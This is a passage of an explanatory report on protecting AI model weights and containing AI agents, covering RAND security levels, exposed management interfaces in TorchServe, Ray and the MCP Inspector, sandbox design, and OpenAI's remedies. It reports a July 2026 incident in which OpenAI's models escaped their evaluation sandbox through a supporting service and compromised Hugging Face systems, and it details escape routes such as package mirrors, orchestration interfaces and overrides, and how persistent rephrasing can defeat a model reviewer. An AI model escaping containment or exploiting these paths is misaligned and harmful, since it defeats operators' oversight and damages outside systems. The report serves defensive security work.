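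RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access in return. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND says operators could build these facilities today with proven technology. This is consistent with its 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible, because the new design gives up much of the flexibility that AI companies want.

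Each of these limits removes maintenance paths. Ordinary remote management needs traffic in both directions, so it can't cross a data diode. Fixed software needs fewer updates and fewer people to install them, but a flaw may remain longer.

An operator that restricts physical access might leave broken servers switched off until a planned visit. If 2% of servers failed each month and technicians came every three months, about 6% would be out of use just before each visit. That much spare capacity would be expensive, but it seems worth paying for to open the room only four times a year.

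### What AI developers have published

Leading developers have published much less about maintenance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares policies from 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It finds that protecting weights is one of the elements the policies share.

The goals that two of these companies published in 2025 fall short of SL5. Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection at about RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model could do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-person approval for access to weights and an early version of the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit but expected to tighten it over time.

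Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's announcement explains who may repair the servers or use their BMCs. The companies have good reasons to withhold this information, and RAND advises companies at SL4 to treat details of their weight security as sensitive. As a result, outsiders can compare the companies' aims but not their maintenance practices. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to its acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

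The policies also change often. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* replaces the Meta framework that METR compared, and Meta plans to review the new one at least once a year.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should give extra protection to internal-only models that are riskier than their public ones. It also mentions that Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026. A limit designed to stop terabytes of weights from leaving would not stop a leak that small.

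### The cost to research

Many people in AI companies worry that strict security would slow research too much. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or a company's culture. Some believed weights could not be secure unless a company drastically cut the number of people with access, for instance to a few dozen at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The experts also disagreed about limiting outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

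These protections can interfere with research and maintenance. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, which already breaks RAND's SL3 rules. SL4 adds a wait of about 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights. Leaving a training run on 10,000 GPUs idle for that long would waste $480,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

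Much research doesn't need direct access to the most sensitive weights. The SL5 draft lets researchers work with less risky models outside the enclaves, where they can experiment without waiting for a full review of their code. RAND expects that better interfaces would let people do more with the weights without being able to copy them. Anthropic reported that limiting outgoing data forced it to learn how data moved through its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

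Supporters of SL5 also don't expect companies to adopt all of it immediately. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* similarly proposes a national programme that would give the United States the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. This approach works well for rules and procedures, which a company can prepare and leave unused. It works less well for hardware, because a company that has bought accelerators without the right memory isolation can't add it in six months.

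*AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments invest in protections that companies can't justify commercially, which could help pay for security hardware. It also warns that cost and limited capacity can delay even fixes that already exist. The experts it consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but RAND had independent reviewers check for such bias.

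The objection is strongest for training, where researchers change things constantly, weaker for running finished models, and weakest for maintenance. Few researchers would notice a strict data limit on the management network, or a rule that every repaired server must pass attestation before receiving weights. A company could adopt both rules now, whatever it decides about the rest of SL5.

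## Management interfaces of AI software and agent sandboxes, 2023 to 2026

The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves that hold model weights, so AI agents have to write and test their code elsewhere. Much of that work happens on clusters run by specialised AI software, which has its own maintenance paths, such as interfaces for loading a model, submitting a job or debugging a tool. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers reported that three such programs accepted instructions from people who had not logged in.

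### TorchServe and the MCP Inspector

TorchServe is an open-source program for running trained models on servers. Its management interface had no authentication and, according to Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, accepted connections from other machines by default. The security company Oligo found thousands of exposed copies, some at very large organisations, and warned that attackers could steal, alter or delete the models. Neither Oligo nor AWS reported any attacks at the time, according to The Record's *AWS warns of ‘ShellTorch’ issue affecting code related to AI models*.

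AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) advised customers to update to version 0.8.2. In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, a user named Bruce objected that the new version only gave a warning for one of the flaws, and a TorchServe developer replied that the update patched all the major issues. In July 2024, AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) disclosed two more flaws in versions up to 0.10.0, one of which again concerned the network ports that TorchServe opened by default.

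Developers use the MCP Inspector to test and debug servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The Inspector did not authenticate requests between its two parts, so an outsider might have been able to run commands on the developer's computer. *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. According to GitLab, the flaw affected every version before 0.14.1, which fixed it. A flaw in a debugging tool like this can affect a whole company, because a developer's computer may hold credentials for the company's clusters.

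### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. In 2023 it ran programs that users submitted without checking who the users were. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists this problem as CVE-2023-48022 but marks it as disputed, because Anyscale, which maintains Ray, did not accept that it was a flaw (NVD, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, 2023).

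Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explained why Ray had no login. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and expected users to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much. It promised to add one later as an extra layer of defence.

Many users did not set up the boundary that Anyscale expected. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting the missing login for seven months and had compromised thousands of servers, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*. The number of victims is uncertain. Oligo observed about 500 exposed internet addresses, each of which might lead to one machine or many. Anyscale said none of its own customers had reported related attacks, and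 it quickly released a tool for checking whether clusters were exposed.

By November 2025, Oligo had counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) describes a new wave of attacks that used victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. The 230,000 figure is for servers that attackers could reach, not servers they had taken over. It may also include decoys, as Moore's 2026 scan of remote-management equipment did.

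Anyscale's reply still has some merit. In December 2025 the organisation that assigns CVE numbers withdrew a separate entry about Ray's login being off by default. It ruled that this was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the entry conflicted with the one from 2023 (OpenCVE, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). The login that Ray eventually gained also needs a protected network around it, because all the machines in a cluster share one token, which never expires and travels unencrypted unless the user adds encryption.

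A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, is harder to reconcile with the reply. Attackers could reach copies of Ray on developers' own computers through an ordinary web browser, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. A developer who kept Ray off the public internet could therefore still have been vulnerable. Version 2.52.0 fixed this in November 2025. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to act. Writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) recommends turning on Ray's login because it also stops this kind of attack.

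Anyscale has since largely changed its position. Shortly before the release of version 2.52.0, Saglam (2025) announced a login in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* and described it as "opt-out". The login was actually off by default, so an administrator who trusted the announcement could have left a cluster without one. According to Ray's documentation, the login is on by default for single-machine clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

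The reply fails most clearly where AI agents are involved. Saglam warns that every host and service inside the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. If an agent's sandbox is inside, the network contains code that nobody has reviewed, so the network can hardly be called trusted. The token helps only if the agent can't read it, but every machine in the cluster has a copy. Operators should therefore run agents' code on machines not connected to Ray's management interfaces.

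### How an agent sandbox is built

An agent's model normally runs on GPUs outside the sandbox. A program called a harness receives each action the model proposes, such as running a test, and passes it to the sandbox. The sandbox carries out the action, and the harness returns the result to the model.

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes the sandboxes the company used for research up to that point. Each run got its own container, a package of files and programs that the operating system keeps apart from others on the same machine. The container gave the agent ordinary tools, such as a command line, Python and sometimes a browser. OpenAI controlled network access separately, and the rules varied by task. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could install software or read web pages through a central cache.

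Agents often need to install software, but letting each of them contact public sites would be risky. OpenAI's sandboxes instead used a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software. The mirror has to accept requests from the sandbox and fetch new packages from outside, so it connects to two networks that the operator wants to keep apart. Rapid7 likewise treats build systems, harnesses and other evaluation infrastructure as part of the containment boundary whenever an agent can reach the internet only through them.

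| Part | Why a sandbox needs it | Why it belongs to the boundary | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Supplies software without direct internet access | It can reach networks that the agent can't | Read-only copies, with a separate system to download them |
| Credential store | Lets the agent use services that require a login | A credential carries its rights wherever someone uses it | Short-lived credentials for each run, kept outside the sandbox |
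| Orchestration interface | Creates, configures and deletes sandboxes | It sets the sandbox's limits and can remove them | No network route from the sandbox |
| Override setting | Allows a command that the sandbox would block | It suspends the limits for that command | A central policy that the agent can't change |

An operator can make the mirror safer by splitting its work between two servers. The first downloads packages from the internet, checks them against an approved list and copies them to the second, which has no internet connection and only answers requests for packages. Agents can contact only the second server and can't write to it, so runs that are meant to be separate can't leave files there for one another. This setup causes some delay when an agent needs a package that nobody has approved yet.

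The same approach works for credentials. The agent can send its request without a credential to a small service outside the sandbox, which checks that the request is allowed, adds the credential and forwards it. The agent gets the result without holding a credential it could reuse. This makes the service worth attacking, so it should accept only the few kinds of request the task needs.

Orchestration software needs the strictest separation from agents because it controls sandboxes the way a cloud's control plane controls virtual machines. An agent that could send it instructions could in principle request a new sandbox with weaker limits, however strong the first one was.

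### Commands that run with extra permissions

A coding agent sometimes needs to do something that its sandbox forbids, such as contacting a new server. Agent tools can have an override for these cases. The override is a maintenance path through the sandbox, much like break-glass access through an organisation's permission rules. In the auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews each action that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and the tool blocks risky actions or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested.

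Using a model as the reviewer avoids the fatigue of a person who has to approve 30 requests a day. But an agent that keeps trying can get past a reviewer that misses some dangerous actions. If the reviewer catches 95% of them and the agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. The tool should stop the run after a few refusals and alert someone, instead of letting the agent rephrase its request indefinitely.

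OpenAI also found in preliminary tests that its models attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often with Codex's normal harness and instructions as with the simpler ones it uses for research. This improvement took little effort, but instructions only make an agent less likely to test the boundary, so the sandbox still has to contain the agent when it does.

The location of the override setting matters as much as the review. An agent may have permission to edit every file in its project, in which case it can change any setting stored there. Administrators need to set the policy centrally, where neither the agent's account nor the user's can change it. If the tool can't read the policy, it should keep the sandbox on.

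Ray's setting for turning off its login is an example of an override that fails safely. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, an administrator has to apply the setting to every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it. If one machine has the login on and another has it off, Ray rejects the connection. The main machine also logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

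Companies can avoid many overrides by preparing more than one kind of sandbox. A task that needs a particular server can start in a sandbox whose network rules allow only that server. The agent then never has to leave its sandbox, so the administrator can disable the override.

### OpenAI's remedies

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their evaluation environment through a supporting service, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and tighter control of model weights. OpenAI's technical report explains the changes in more detail.

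OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. This is the most direct response to the incident, and it would also help with software like TorchServe and Ray, whose management interfaces accepted requests from anyone who could connect. Where possible, replacing a service with a simpler one is probably the best of the three options, because a general-purpose package server has many functions that an agent never needs, and any of them may contain a flaw.

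High-risk code now has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so a flaw in that system may expose all of them. An agent that took full control of a virtual machine's operating system would still have to get through the hypervisor and the simulated devices that connect the machine to its host. An expert told The Stack that this makes escape considerably harder but not impossible. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reported for Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain the most capable agents.

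OpenAI therefore also puts two layers of network isolation around these workloads, one at the sandbox and another in the cluster's infrastructure. Further controls should prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. These measures address both orchestration interfaces and management interfaces left open by default, by keeping the sandbox from reaching them.

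The benefit depends on how independent the two layers are. Suppose each layer wrongly allows a forbidden connection in one configuration out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will allow it in one out of 10,000. But if half of each layer's errors come from a shared list of permitted addresses, both will fail in about one out of 200, which is 50 times as often. Different teams should maintain the two sets of rules, and no single account should be able to change both. Even then, an agent that actively searches for gaps will find a way through more often than these figures suggest, because they only describe accidental errors.

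OpenAI is also developing a way to stop evaluations quickly. Responders could halt all runs of a certain type, by a certain kind of agent or of a certain task, without first finding each one. A separate system monitors the models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

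Many agents working in parallel can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert soon enough, which seems a better default for risky tests. An unnecessary stop that wastes 500 GPU-hours costs about $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and the company can repeat the evaluation later.

Staff also have to be willing to use the stop. In late June OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to one of these evaluations, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The company now plans to specify who decides when to pause a run and which behaviour requires escalation. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with the incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence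 of how well it would detect something new.

| Weakness | OpenAI's most relevant remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Management interfaces without a login, as in TorchServe and Ray | Two layers of network isolation | Interfaces that the sandbox is allowed to reach |
| Package mirrors with wider access than the agent | Hardened supporting services | Unknown flaws in the services OpenAI keeps |
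| Containers that share an operating system | Virtual-machine sandboxes | Flaws in the hypervisor |
| Orchestration interfaces that can loosen a sandbox's limits | Controls on changing network limits | Stolen accounts of authorised staff |
| Credentials shared between runs | Removal from new research workloads in early July | Other credentials that an agent can find |
| Overrides for blocked commands | Rapid stopping, after a problem appears | Whatever the agent did before the stop |
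| Debugging tools on developers' computers, as with the MCP Inspector | None | The need for logins and updates on those computers |

The last row matters because OpenAI's plan mainly covers research clusters, but agents also run on ordinary laptops that hold the developer's files and credentials. Two of the flaws described here affected software on such machines. The plan was also incomplete when OpenAI published the report. For example, OpenAI already required virtual machines for high-risk code but was still developing the tools for stopping evaluations.

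### Design rules for sandboxes

Agents should not share credentials. If 2,000 runs use one credential, no one can tell from a log of its use which agent was responsible, and cancelling it interrupts all 2,000. Giving each run its own credential solves both problems, especially if the credential expires when the run ends. Each credential should also give access only to what its run needs, since one with administrator rights would be just as dangerous as a shared one.

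The workload should not be able to reach any administrative interface, including the sandbox's own orchestration software, the package mirror's administration pages, and the BMCs and serial consoles of the underlying machines. A service used by both agents and administrators should give each group a separate interface on a separate network. An operator can test this by running a harmless program in a sandbox. The program tries to connect to each interface on a list and reports any success. Repeating the test after every repair or update is worthwhile, because maintenance can restore a default setting that someone had changed.

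An agent should not have access to overrides or the logs of their use. It can ask for an exception, but only a person or system that it can't influence should be able to grant it, for one action and a limited time. The agent's explanation of why it needs permission could influence the approver and may be mistaken or misleading, so the approval page should show the exact action and what it would affect.

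Operators should recover from a clean image instead of repairing a sandbox that an agent may have altered. Underhill recommends reinstalling cluster machines automatically and changing credentials regularly, so that intruders can't stay for long. For agent sandboxes, it makes sense to do both after every run. If a new virtual machine takes ten seconds to start and a run lasts an hour, the delay adds about 0.3% to the run time.

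Supporting services also need to be rebuilt from a clean image after an incident, since a new sandbox gives little protection if it connects to a package mirror that an agent has changed. Operators should first save a copy of the old storage for investigators, as OpenAI did when it took its compromised package service offline on 5 July. They then need to issue new credentials and check that the image includes the relevant fixes, or the rebuilt service will have the same flaw. Installing a clean image doesn't change the server's firmware, so if an agent might have gained control of the physical machine, the operator also has to check or reinstall the firmware, including the BMC's, before using that machine again.
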